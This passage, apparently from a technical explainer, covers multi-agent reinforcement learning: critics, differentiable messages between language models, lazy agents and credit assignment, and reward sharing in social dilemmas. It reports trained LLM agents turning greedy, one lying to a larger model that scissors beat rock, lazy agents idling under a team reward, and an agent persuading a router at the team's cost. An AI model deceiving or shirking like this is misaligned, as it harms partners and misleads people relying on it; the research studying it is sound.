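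The reason is that a separate critic learns the average of what the central critic knows:

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i)=\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\mid h_i,a_i\big]$$

Agent $i$ cannot act on the others' histories, so its policy update must average over them with either kind of critic. This averaging happens during the policy update if the critic is central, and earlier, while the critic is learning, if it is separate. The result extends the joint-gradient theorem of Peshkin and colleagues from actual returns to critics' estimates.

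The Climb Game, which Lyu and colleagues took from earlier work by Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier, shows what this means for cooperation. Two agents each pick one of three actions and receive a common payoff:

| | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B | Agent 2 picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 picks B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 picks C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

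If both agents begin by choosing at random, agent 1's expected payoffs are (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3 for A, −7.7 for B and 3.7 for C. Agent 2's are −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, so both learn to favour C. A central critic quickly learns that A with A is worth 11, but each policy's update still averages the 11 with the −30 and the 0. In 50 runs with each method, agents trained with either kind of critic ended up choosing C and C, worth 5, while a central controller always found the 11. Longer training might raise the payoff to 7, because agent 2 could still gain 1 by switching to B. At 7, either agent would lower the payoff by changing its action alone.

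The second theorem is that the variance of the updates, meaning how much they differ from one sample to the next, is at least as large with a central critic as with separate critics. Lyu and colleagues adapt the example of the two controllers that choose food and drink, so that cereal with milk is worth 3, pickles with vodka 1, and the other combinations nothing. If the other agent picks milk or vodka with equal probability, a separate critic values cereal at 1.5 every time. A central critic values it at 3 when the other agent picks milk and at 0 when it picks vodka. The average is the same, but the updates vary more with the central critic.

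In practice, critics are never perfectly accurate. A separate critic has to learn an average that shifts whenever the partners change, so its values are more likely to be out of date. A central critic has steadier values to learn but passes more noise to the policies. Which problem matters more depends on the task.

The experiments reflect this trade-off. The two kinds of critic performed about equally on most tasks, including the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the video game. Separate critics did better on several others, including Dec-Tiger, in which two agents face two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger. The agents can listen for noisy clues before opening a door. The best result requires both to open the right door at the same moment, and opening different doors brings a penalty of 100. Agents with a central critic learned to open an agreed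 door immediately, without listening. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to unstable policies, which made it too unlikely that both agents would time their choice correctly.

The large advantages that Lowe and colleagues found are harder to explain. One likely reason is that MADDPG learns from stored past attempts. These mislead a separate critic once the partners have changed, but a central critic can still use them because it receives the partners' actions. Lyu and colleagues assume that attempts come from the current policies. Their theorem also concerns accurate critics, and agents with separate critics may have failed the speaker-listener task because those critics never became accurate. Under either explanation, the benefit comes from better estimates of the agents' existing rewards.

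The same design choice distinguishes two versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that limits how much a single update can change a policy. In multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), a central critic receives the global state and the reward, and every actor's update uses the critic's values, according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025). In independent PPO, each agent has its own critic, which receives only that agent's information. If the task has a team reward, both versions train the agents to maximise it.

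Central information can push the policies in the wrong direction. Many methods give the critic the true state of the simulated world but not the agents' histories. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this can bias the gradient when the agents cannot observe the state. In Dec-Tiger, for example, agents can listen to work out which door hides a tiger. Listening does not move the tiger, so a critic that receives only the state assigns the same value before and after. Its estimates do not reflect what the agents have learned, so training can undervalue listening.

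Their remedy is a critic that receives both the state and the histories. This removes the bias but increases variance further, a trade-off they consider worthwhile in most cases. They found few large differences on popular benchmarks, but point out that agents in those benchmarks often observe nearly everything they need, so the bias would not show up there.

A developer who wants more coordination than the reward produces can add a term to the objective. Roy, Barde and colleagues (2020), in *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a central critic can guide agents towards coordinated behaviour only after they have found it by luck. They compare two agents to the wheels of a vehicle that moves only when both turn the same way. One of their methods, TeamReg, trains each agent to predict its teammates' actions and to act as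 its teammates predict. This changes the training objective, which now rewards agents for being predictable as well as for doing the task. TeamReg helped in some cooperative tasks but not all, and it could hurt performance in environments with an opponent.

### Gradients that pass through messages

In all these methods, a message reaches its receiver as an ordinary observation. That makes it hard to learn what to send. If the speaker names the right colour but the listener goes the wrong way, the reward is low and the update makes the speaker less likely to name the right colour. Lowe and colleagues suspect that such inconsistent signals caused the failures in their speaker-listener task.

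If the message $m$ is a continuous quantity, training can do better. Let $L$ be the listener's loss and $\theta_1$ the speaker's weights. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_1}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial\theta_1}$$

The first factor measures how a small change in the message would affect the listener's loss, so the speaker's update depends on how the message affected the listener as well as on whether the attempt went well.

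Three methods from 2016 illustrate the move from separate to joint training. In RIAL, sending a message is another action, and the sender learns from reward which message to choose. In DIAL, messages are continuous during training, so backpropagation can use the receiver's error to adjust the sender's weights, but the agents send discrete symbols during execution. CommNet links the agents more closely. Each agent's network receives an average of the other agents' internal activations, and backpropagation trains the whole system together.

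When the channel is differentiable, training adjusts the sender's weights to reduce the receiver's loss. If the sender has no other loss, the two share one training objective. Gradients can also pass between parts with opposed losses, such as the generator and discriminator in a GAN. The connection determines how precisely one part can adapt to the other, while the losses determine whether that adaptation lowers or raises the other part's loss.

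A recent system applies the idea to language models. Zou, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems*, connect existing models into a loop called RecursiveMAS. In one version, a planner based on Google's Gemma passes its work to a reviewer based on Meta's Llama, which passes its own to a solver based on Alibaba's Qwen. The models exchange no text. Each one produces a series of hidden states, the internal vectors from which a language model would normally choose its next word, and a small trained network called a link converts them into inputs for the next model:

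$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{out}}(h)=W_3h+W_2\,\sigma(W_1h)$$

Here $h$ is a hidden state, the $W$s are trained matrices and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The solver's hidden states go back to the planner for another round, and the solver writes an answer only in the last round.

The language models stay frozen. Training first separately prepares a second kind of link inside each model. It then runs the whole loop, compares the final answer with the correct one, and sends that single error back through every model and every round to adjust the links between the models. These steps train about 13 million parameters, 0.31% of the total. If the models exchanged text instead, most of this error signal would be blocked. When a model is nearly certain of its next word, a small change in its hidden state doesn't change the word, so the gradient is close to zero. Zou and colleagues prove a version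 of this under stated assumptions, and show that their links keep the gradient from vanishing.

After three rounds, the system scored 86.7% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 73.3% for a version whose models communicate in text. It also ran about 2.4 times as fast on average and used 75.6% fewer tokens. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap is about four problems, and a problem counted as solved if any of ten attempts was right. The gap was smaller on a set of mathematics problems (88.0% against 85.8%) and on medical questions (79.3% against 77.0%). The paper's headline gain of 8.3% over the best alternative is relative; the average gain in the same results is 5.7 percentage points.

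The comparison gives the models richer messages and also passes gradients through those messages, so it can't show how much of the gain came from training the links on one final loss.

### A channel between agents, or a layer in one network?

Zou and colleagues describe each model in the loop as acting like a layer of a larger recursive network. This is literally correct for training, because the loop is one differentiable function from question to answer, with one loss. The learning procedure treats a link between two models much as it treats a connection inside one.

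Other facts about the system count against calling it a single network. Each model can answer questions by itself, which no layer of an image classifier can do, and each has its own instructions and keeps the weights from its original developer. But this independence matters less within the loop than it would in a team that communicates in text. A replacement solver from another model family could read the planner's text immediately, but it would need new links before it could use the planner's hidden states. The planner, reviewer and solver also all work on the same question, so none of them has private information.

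DIAL's agents are easier to regard as separate. During training, gradients connect them as closely as the layers of a single network, but at execution each agent has its own observations and must choose a discrete message without access to what the others know. So whether the parts connected by a trained channel still count as separate agents depends less on how gradients passed through it than on what each part can observe and do after training.

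Neither description determines what goal the agents learn. Even precise gradients cannot correct a habit that doesn't affect the final answer in training, such as a planner always proposing a method that happened to suit every training problem. Such habits could be harder to find in RecursiveMAS than in a team that exchanges text. Anthropic's engineers could see their searchers duplicating each other's work because they could read the instructions and searches, whereas the only readable output of RecursiveMAS is the solver's final answer.

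## Why do some agents in a jointly rewarded team stop contributing?

Joint training sometimes produces what researchers call a lazy agent, which does almost nothing while its partner does the work and both receive the team reward. Whether such an agent has a goal of its own, as a person who lets colleagues do the work might, depends on why it stopped contributing.

### How one agent's success discourages another

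Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) named the problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. They found it when a centralised learner, a single program that chose the actions of two agents in a small maze, learned to use one agent and leave the other nearly idle. They attribute this to one agent learning a useful policy first. When the other then tries things out, it gets in its partner's way and lowers the team reward, so training discourages it from exploring. They compare this to a two-player football team rewarded for each goal. The weaker player's shots turn out worse on average, so that player learns to stop shooting.

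An invented example shows how this works. A searcher and a checker write reports together, and both receive the report's score. Once both know their jobs, the scores are:

| | Checker idles | Checker works |
|---|---|---|
| **Searcher idles** | 0 | 2 |
| **Searcher works** | 6 | 10 |

An untrained checker sometimes deletes good material. If the searcher has prepared the report well, the team scores 10 when the check succeeds, 3 when it fails, and 6 when the checker does nothing. If a fraction $p$ of checks succeed, the average score with checking is $10p+3(1-p)=3+7p$, which is higher than 6 only if $p$ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. A checker that succeeds one time in five averages only 4.4, so training makes it idle more often, and it then gets less of the practice that would raise $p$.

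The checker has a reason to stop checking only because the searcher improved first. Earlier, while the searcher was still useless, there was nothing for a failed check to spoil, so it didn't lower the team's reward, and a successful check raised the reward by 2.

Sunehag and colleagues tested this in three tasks in which each agent could see only a few squares ahead. In Fetch, the team scores 3 points when an agent picks up an object at the far end of the maze and 5 more when it brings the object back. The team does best when one agent sets out as the other returns. In Switch, the agents start at opposite ends and must get past each other, on some maps through narrow corridors. In Checkers, the team gains 10 points when the first agent eats an apple and loses 10 when it eats a lemon, but gains or loses only 1 when the second agent does. Lemons block the way to the apples, so the second agent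 should eat the lemons and leave the apples to its partner.

The researchers ran each design ten times on each map, for 50,000 episodes per run. Centralised learners did poorly, and so did independent learners that received the team reward directly. Independent learners also receive what the researchers call spurious rewards. For example, if an agent is facing a wall when its unseen partner delivers an object, the agent receives 5 points for facing the wall.

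### How a larger team hides each agent's effect

Spurious rewards become more of a problem as the team grows. Suppose the team reward is a sum, $R=r_1+\dots+r_n$, and each agent's part contains independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. One agent has found an action that raises its own part by $\delta$ on average. Variances of independent quantities add, so the noise in $R$ has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, and the agent's signal-to-noise ratio is

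$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}$$

With $\delta=1$ and $\sigma=2$, the ratio is 0.5 for an agent on its own, 0.17 in a team of nine and 0.05 in a team of a hundred. Averaging over more attempts reduces the noise, but the number of attempts needed grows in proportion to $n$. To estimate the new action's effect with a standard error half the size of the effect, an agent that already knows the average reward without the action needs 16 attempts on its own, 144 in the team of nine and 1,600 in the team of a hundred.

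None of this changes the average direction in which the team reward moves the policies, because each agent's update is still its share of the joint gradient, as Peshkin and colleagues proved. But individual updates can be mostly noise, and an agent whose effect is hard to detect improves slowly. If its partner improves faster, the agent can end up in the checker's position, where its attempts actually lower the reward.

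### Isolating one agent's effect

Working out how much each agent contributed to a shared outcome is called credit assignment. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), set a condition for any local reward $g_i$ that replaces the team reward $G$. If two outcomes $z$ and $z'$ differ only in what agent $i$ did, then

$$g_i(z)>g_i(z')\quad\text{exactly when}\quad G(z)>G(z')$$

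An agent that raises its local reward by changing its own action must therefore also raise the team's. The difference reward meets this condition:

$$D_i(z)=G(z)-G(z_{-i})$$

Here $z_{-i}$ is the same situation without agent $i$, or with the agent taking a fixed default action. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent did, so changing its action changes $D_i$ and $G$ by the same amount.

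In the example, suppose the searcher works and the checker has learned its job. The team reward is 10 if the checker works and 6 if it idles, so the checker's difference reward is 10 − 6 = 4 if it works and 6 − 6 = 0 if it idles. In the noisy sum above, everything except the agent's own part cancels, so the noise returns to $\sigma$ regardless of team size. The drawback is that computing the difference reward requires knowing what would have happened without the agent, which usually takes a second run or a detailed model of the task.

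A method called COMA estimates that comparison with a central critic. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues introduced it in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2018). It compares the action an agent took with the average over the actions it might have taken, while holding the other agents' actions fixed:

$$A_i=Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid h_i)\,Q\big(\mathbf{h},(a_i',\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big)$$

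If the checker currently works a quarter of the time, the average is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7. Working then receives a credit of 3 and idling receives −1. The gap is 4, the same as under the difference reward and the plain team reward.

The gap stays the same because subtracting any baseline that ignores an agent's own output leaves that agent's average gradient unchanged, as Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*. The probabilities of the agent's possible outputs sum to 1, so the terms $\nabla\log\pi_i$, weighted by those probabilities, sum to zero, and multiplying them all by the same baseline still gives zero. Such a baseline can therefore help only by reducing noise.

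Better credit assignment does not solve every case of laziness. The untrained checker lowers the average score from 6 to 4.4, so its difference reward for working is −1.6. This accurately reflects its contribution at its present level of skill, but it still rewards idling over working. To become useful, the checker has to practise where its mistakes do less harm, or acquire the skill some other way.

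### Splitting the team's value

A different approach is to let the network itself learn how to divide the team's value. In Sunehag and colleagues' value-decomposition networks (VDN), each agent has a value function of its own, and training fits their sum to the team's return:

$$Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\approx\sum_i\tilde Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

The error in the sum passes back into every agent's network. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own function. Because the total is a sum, these choices together make up the joint action with the highest total.

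This form works well when the agents' contributions are roughly additive. In Fetch, Sunehag and colleagues found that each agent's learned value rose mainly before its own pick-ups and deliveries, although the team reward did not distinguish between the two agents' successes. Designs with value decomposition did much better overall than the centralised and independent learners, but on the one-corridor version of Fetch, the agents with separate weights still had a lazy member. Agents that shared weights and received a role identifier learned the task perfectly. A likely reason is that whatever one agent learns is available to the other, so neither stays unskilled next to a competent partner.

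A sum cannot represent interactions between agents. In the example, the checker adds 2 to the score when the searcher idles and 4 when the searcher works, but a sum has to give the checker the same gain in both cases. If all four outcomes count equally, the closest sum gives the checker a gain of 3 and is wrong by 0.5 in every cell of the table, though the best pair of actions still gets the highest value.

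When the agents' actions interact more strongly, a sum of per-agent values can favor the wrong pair of actions. In the Climb Game from the previous section, a sum fitted to random play ranks each agent's actions by their average payoffs, so both agents choose C and earn 5 instead of the 11 available from another pair.

QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the sum with a more flexible mixture:

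$$Q_{\text{tot}}=f(\tilde Q_1,\ldots,\tilde Q_n;s),\qquad \frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial\tilde Q_i}\ge 0$$

A mixing network computes $f$, and it may combine the agents' values differently in each state $s$. The only restriction is that raising one agent's value must never lower the total, so that the agents' separate best choices together form the best joint choice. In the example, the score is $6a+2b+2ab$, where $a$ is 1 if the searcher works and 0 if it idles, and $b$ is the same for the checker. QMIX can represent this score exactly because it never falls when either agent starts to work.

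QMIX cannot represent cases in which an agent's better action depends on what its partner does at the same moment. Suppose the two agents' edits clash, so that the report scores 5 when both work. The checker should then work only if the searcher idles. But the checker's value function must rank its two actions without the searcher's choice as an input, and a monotone mixture preserves that ranking whatever the searcher does. The two taxis that should serve different groups of passengers have the same problem. A team trained with QMIX might still settle on a good pair of actions, but its estimates for the other pairs will be wrong.

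### Lazy agents in language-model teams

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found lazy agents in ReMA, a method that trains a planner and a reasoner to solve mathematics problems together. The planner proposes steps and monitors progress, and the reasoner is supposed to carry out the calculations. Both run on the same weights with different instructions, and every turn receives credit for the final answer. One might expect this team reward to discourage laziness, because language models usually take turns and an agent that contributes nothing leaves its partner with less to work with.

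In one exchange, the question was how many ways the letters of ELLIPSE can be arranged. The planner did the whole calculation itself but overlooked the repeated E and got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoner's first reply was blank, and it repeated 2,520 after the planner declared the task finished.

To measure each agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to everything an agent had written in one step. They then compared the model's predictions for the next step with and without the block, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A value near zero means the step had almost no effect on those predictions. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

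Accuracy fell only slightly on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, where the pair scored 75.0% before training and 74.4% after it, a difference of three problems. Instructing the reasoner never to give trivial replies raised the score only to 75.6%. The loss was clearer across seven benchmarks, where the trained pair based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 52.0%, while a single agent trained from the same model averaged 55.1%.

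Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness partly to the training objective, which divides each turn's update by the number of turns in the attempt. If a two-turn exchange and a four-turn exchange both reach the right answer, each turn of the shorter one gets twice the weight. Early in training, exchanges with blank or copied replies were also shorter, so training reinforced successful lazy exchanges more strongly than longer successful ones. The bias favours short exchanges only when they succeed. Zhang and colleagues claim that it also favours them when both exchanges fail, but under their formula the larger weight then penalises the shorter one more.

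Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division by turns and adds two bonuses. One, the influence bonus, is based on how much each step affects the next, averaged over similar steps in different attempts. The other rewards the reasoner for discarding its earlier work and starting again when that helps. With these changes, both agents' influence grew during training and the average score rose to 58.4%. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the full method scored 52.3%, compared with 47.9% when the division was kept and 45.3% without the influence bonus. But an influential step isn't necessarily a useful one, so the influence bonus doesn't in general meet Wolpert and Tumer's condition.

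Removing an agent and rerunning the task measures its contribution more directly. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, did this with a Thinker that drafts the reasoning and a Solver that gives the final answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's reward minus what the Solver earns alone, so a Thinker that makes no difference receives zero. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to grade, so the Solver's reward combines the pair's result with the Solver's result alone.

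Compared with a shared reward, this method raised MATH500 scores by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for four base models under one training algorithm. Results on other tests were mixed. On AMC23, a smaller set of competition problems, one model fell from 57.5% to 45.0% and another rose from 42.5% to 52.5%. The method also needs extra runs, and the shared-reward training was not given extra computation to match. The Kimi team instead avoided the problem by freezing the sub-agents and training only the orchestrator.

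### How much does cleaner credit help?

Ben-Gal and Tong tested the noise explanation more directly. Several copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, each with its own small set of trainable weights, answered the same school mathematics problem. A router program chose one answer, and only that answer was graded. Under a shared reward, every agent received that grade. Their alternative reward was an estimate of each agent's removal contribution, meaning the expected reward with the agent minus the expected reward if the router had to choose among the others.

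Noise here is the mean squared size of an agent's update, as a fraction of what the shared reward gives on the same answers. With a router that picked at random, the removal estimate's noise for one agent role was 0.41 with three agents, 0.15 with six and 0.09 with nine. The trend makes sense, because in a team of nine, eight out of nine grades are for another agent's answer. The shared reward passes all the variation in those grades on to every agent, while the removal estimate filters most of it out.

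Lower noise did not improve training with three agents. The removal estimate divides by the router's probability of picking each answer. The router in this experiment learned to predict which answers were right, and when it became confident, some of those probabilities became very small. Late in training, the estimate was 15.4 times as noisy as the shared reward. Ben-Gal and Tong designed a hybrid signal without the division. Its noise averaged 0.73 times that of the shared reward across early and late measurements.

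They had committed to four predictions about training with three agents, and all failed. They expected that the hybrid would beat the removal estimate, that it would at least match the shared reward, that the shared reward would beat the removal estimate, and that the gains would follow the order of the noise. Over seven runs of each method, accuracy rose by 4.6 points with the shared reward, 3.4 with the removal estimate and 3.3 with the hybrid, but these differences were not statistically significant.

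With nine agents, the removal estimate did help. Six of the nine were trained, and the router again picked at random. The researchers compared agents within the same team that differed only in whether they were trained with the removal estimate or the shared reward. At the three learning rates in the main test, the agent with the removal estimate gained more accuracy in 24 of 30 comparisons. At the highest of those rates, accuracy collapsed in 4 of 10 agents with the shared reward and in none with the removal estimate.

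This supports the idea that noise from teammates can hold back learning in a large team but matter little in a small one. It is weaker evidence about laziness, because the agents answered separately and did not divide any work, so an agent that failed to improve could not have been leaving its task to a partner.

### The same effect inside one network

Parts of a single network can also stop learning because another part learned first, even without rewards or exploration. A multi-modal network takes in several kinds of input, such as pictures and sound. A common design has a separate encoder for each kind and adds their scores. Suppose the network has to answer yes or no, the right answer is yes, and the encoders give scores $f_1$ and $f_2$. The probability of yes is $\sigma(f_1+f_2)$, where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function, and with the usual loss the gradient for both scores is the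 same:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_1}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_2}=\sigma(f_1+f_2)-1$$

At the start, both scores are 0, the probability is 0.5 and the gradient has size 0.5. If the picture encoder learns quickly and reaches a score of 3, the probability rises to 0.953 and the gradient shrinks to 0.047. The sound encoder now receives less than a tenth of the original gradient on this example, even though it has learned nothing yet.

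Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) call this modality competition. In *Modality Competition*, they prove for a simplified kind of data that joint training can leave some of a network's inputs unlearned. Which inputs the network learns depends partly on how well each encoder's random starting weights match its input. This helps explain why a network trained on the best single input sometimes beats one trained on all of them. In *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022) propose slowing the updates to the leading encoder so that the other can catch up.

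### Is a lazy agent a free rider?

Li and colleagues use the term "free-riding" for language-model agents that contribute little under a shared reward. The term comes from economics, where it describes people who share in a benefit without paying their part of the cost. Few people would say that the sound encoder is free-riding on the picture encoder.

A human free rider saves something by not working. Suppose ten people share a firm's profits equally, and an extra effort by one of them would cost that person 4 and raise profits by 10. The person's share of the gain is 1, so they lose 3 by making the effort, although the group as a whole would gain 6. Bengt Holmström analysed this conflict in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). If $R(e)$ is the team's profit when one person makes effort $e$ at private cost $c(e)$, the two objectives are

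$$\text{worker in a team of }n:\ \frac{R(e)}{n}-c(e)\qquad\qquad\text{jointly rewarded agent: } R(e)$$

Each agent receives the whole team reward, with no penalty for effort, so any extra effort that raises the team's reward raises the agent's own reward by the same amount. An agent therefore can't gain by idling while its partner loses. It idles either because its updates were too noisy to show that working helps, or because its early attempts lowered the reward and it never learned to do better.

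Sunehag and colleagues' centralised learner controlled both agents and evaluated their joint actions with one value function, yet one agent stayed idle. Conflicting interests between learners could not have caused this, because there was only one learner.

The two explanations also make different predictions. If noise is the cause, a cleaner estimate of the same team reward should get the agent working, because it reduces the noise without changing the average gradient. If lack of skill is the cause, the agent should start contributing once it has learned its job separately and returned to the team. A free rider would stay idle in both cases, because it would still lose more than it gained by working.

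A developer can give an agent an incentive to stop contributing by applying a penalty that only that agent bears. Many training setups penalise long outputs to save computation. Suppose each agent receives a reward of 1 when the team succeeds, and a check of 2,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a language model writes) raises the chance of success by 0.05. If the checker alone loses 0.00003 per token, it gains 0.05 in expected reward from the check but loses 0.06, so it earns more by skipping it. If the developer only wants the team to succeed, the checker's training objective now differs from the team's.

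If the developer's own goal counts tokens at that rate, skipping the check is right for the team too. A conflict can still arise when one agent reduces its own penalty in a way that increases another's. A planner that shortens its instructions by 500 tokens reduces its penalty by 0.015. If the reasoner then needs 3,000 more tokens to work out what the planner meant, its penalty rises by 0.09, and the team is worse off by 0.075. Giving every agent the same penalty, based on the team's total length, would remove this conflict. The division by turns in ReMA is also not a private penalty, because it depends on the length of the whole exchange.

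A local reward can also give an agent an objective that differs from the team's, even when effort isn't penalised. Ben-Gal and Tong analyse a winner-take-all rule, which rewards only the agent whose answer the router picks. The rule is less noisy than the shared reward, but they prove that it trains each agent to maximise its own expected reward from being picked. Suppose one agent is right 60% of the time, its competitor is right 90% of the time, and the router picks each equally often. The team is right 75% of the time, and the first agent earns 0.30 on average. If the first agent learns to write more persuasively, so that the router picks it 80% of the time, it earns 0.48 while the team's accuracy falls to 66%. This violates Wolpert and Tumer's condition, because the agent's reward rises as the team's falls.

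In eight small simulated systems where the results could be computed exactly, teams trained with the winner-take-all rule always ended up performing worse than teams trained with the shared reward. In measurements on language models, the bias was too small to detect reliably. The rule does not cause this harm when the router picks agents at random, because an agent then cannot influence how often it is chosen.

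## What changes when each agent is trained on its own reward?

When each agent is trained on its own reward, one agent can gain from another's loss. This can't happen when agents receive a common reward, though they can still settle on a poor plan or stop contributing. Much of the research on agents with their own rewards uses social dilemmas, in which every agent has an incentive to act in a way that leaves all of them worse off if they all do it.

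### Learned conflict

In the video game Gathering, two agents earn one point for each apple they collect, and the apples grow back after a delay. The agents can also fire a beam at each other. Hits earn no points, but two of them remove the other agent from the game for a while. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained independent learners on this game in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. The agents learned to fire often when apples grew back slowly or when hits removed a rival for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful. At the highest abundance, apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, so an agent gained nothing by removing the other.

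In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them catches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are close. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for joint captures was bigger or the capture distance was wider. Some wolves learned to find each other before hunting, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

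Larger networks had opposite effects in the two games. In Gathering, agents with larger networks fired more often at every level of scarcity, according to DeepMind (2017). In Wolfpack, agents with larger networks hunted alone less often. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by how hard each behavior is to learn, since hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting with a partner is harder than hunting alone. Therefore, how much agents with separate rewards fight depends on their abilities and surroundings as well as their rewards.

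In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on three social dilemmas, with each player's own payoff as its reward. All of the models became greedy in all three games, even though they had already learned a good deal about human cooperation.

In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of several rounds. Each round, they receive private hands of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, and then each claims a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the coins are divided in proportion to the claims. The players do best overall if they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more. That player gets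 100 points and the other gets none, for an average of 50. If both claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

The trained agents averaged exactly 27.5. They usually told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins. Each agent trained against a copy of itself, so even a shared policy did not prevent the conflict.

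When Piche and colleagues rewarded both players with the sum of their payoffs, the average rose to 49.9. But these cooperative agents scored only 17.5 against the greedy agents, which scored 50.6. A Qwen agent also learned to exploit a larger model it was trained against, sometimes by telling it that scissors beat rock. The larger model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, had not been trained on the game and ran with low reasoning effort.

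### How much sharing is enough?

A developer doesn't have to choose between fully separate and fully shared rewards. With two agents, the reward for agent $i$ can be a mixture of its own payoff $u_i$ and the other's payoff $u_j$:

$$r_i=(1-w)\,u_i+w\,u_j$$

The reward mixing weight $w$ is the share of an agent's training reward that comes from the other agent's result. At $w=0$ the rewards are separate. At $w=0.5$ each agent receives half of the total, which makes this a common-payoff game.

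The prisoner's dilemma shows what happens in between. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent's mixed reward is then:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | $5w$ |
| **Agent defects** | $5(1-w)$ | 1 |

Cooperating is better against a partner that defects if $5w>1$, so $w$ must be above 0.2. It is better against a partner that cooperates if $3>5(1-w)$, so $w$ must be above 0.4. Cooperation is therefore dominant, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other agent does, once $w$ exceeds 0.4, and defection is dominant when $w$ is below 0.2.

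Between the two thresholds, each agent does best by choosing the opposite of what its partner chooses. At $w=0.3$, for example, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3.5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, while an agent facing a defector gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A little sharing may therefore produce a very unequal result, since the agents can settle into an equilibrium in which one always cooperates and gets nothing while the other gets 5. At $w=0.45$, the agents still have different training objectives, but they behave as they would with a team reward.

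The same calculation helps explain how training on separate rewards can set copies of one model against each other. If the partner cooperates with probability $q$, the gradient of an agent's expected mixed reward with respect to its own probability of cooperating is

$$5w-1-q$$

With separate rewards this is negative for every $q$, so training makes cooperation less likely. But if both agents run on the same weights and cooperate with probability $p$, their average payoff is $1+3p-p^2$, which rises from 1 to 3 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. Both would gain from cooperating more, but training never moves them that way because each update ignores how the agent's choice affects its partner's payoff. Piche and colleagues' agents also ended up defecting, even though they played repeated games, in which retaliation is possible.

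In a stag hunt, less sharing is needed. Both agents get 4 if they hunt a stag together. An agent that hunts a hare gets 3 if the other goes after the stag and 1 if the other also hunts a hare, and an agent that hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Hunting the stag is the better choice if

$$2q+3w-1>0$$

where $q$ is the probability that the partner also does so. With separate rewards, an agent needs a partner that hunts the stag more than half of the time. Once $w$ is above one third, it should hunt the stag regardless.

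One agent that cares about its partner's reward can be enough to get both to hunt the stag. If that agent always hunts the stag, a selfish partner earns 4 by joining and 3 by hunting a hare, so it learns to join. Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer found in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) that making a single agent care about its partner's reward made good outcomes more likely and could raise that agent's own long-run payoff. The effect also appeared in more complex games in which the agents learned from raw pixels. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, a selfish partner would exploit an agent trained this way.

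OpenAI changed the degree of sharing during training. Its system OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes, by OpenAI's account, with each player controlling one character, or hero. Irpan (2018) expected the five networks to need some form of communication, but each simply chose its own hero's actions. The only direct encouragement for teamwork was a setting called team spirit. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines it as a weight $\tau$ between each hero's own reward $\rho_i$ and the average over the team:

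$$r_i=(1-\tau)\,\rho_i+\tau\,\bar\rho$$

Full team spirit corresponds to a reward mixing weight of 0.8, not 1, because the average includes the hero's own reward. Team spirit affected rewards that went only to the hero that had acted, but not those that every hero received anyway, such as 5 points for winning the match.

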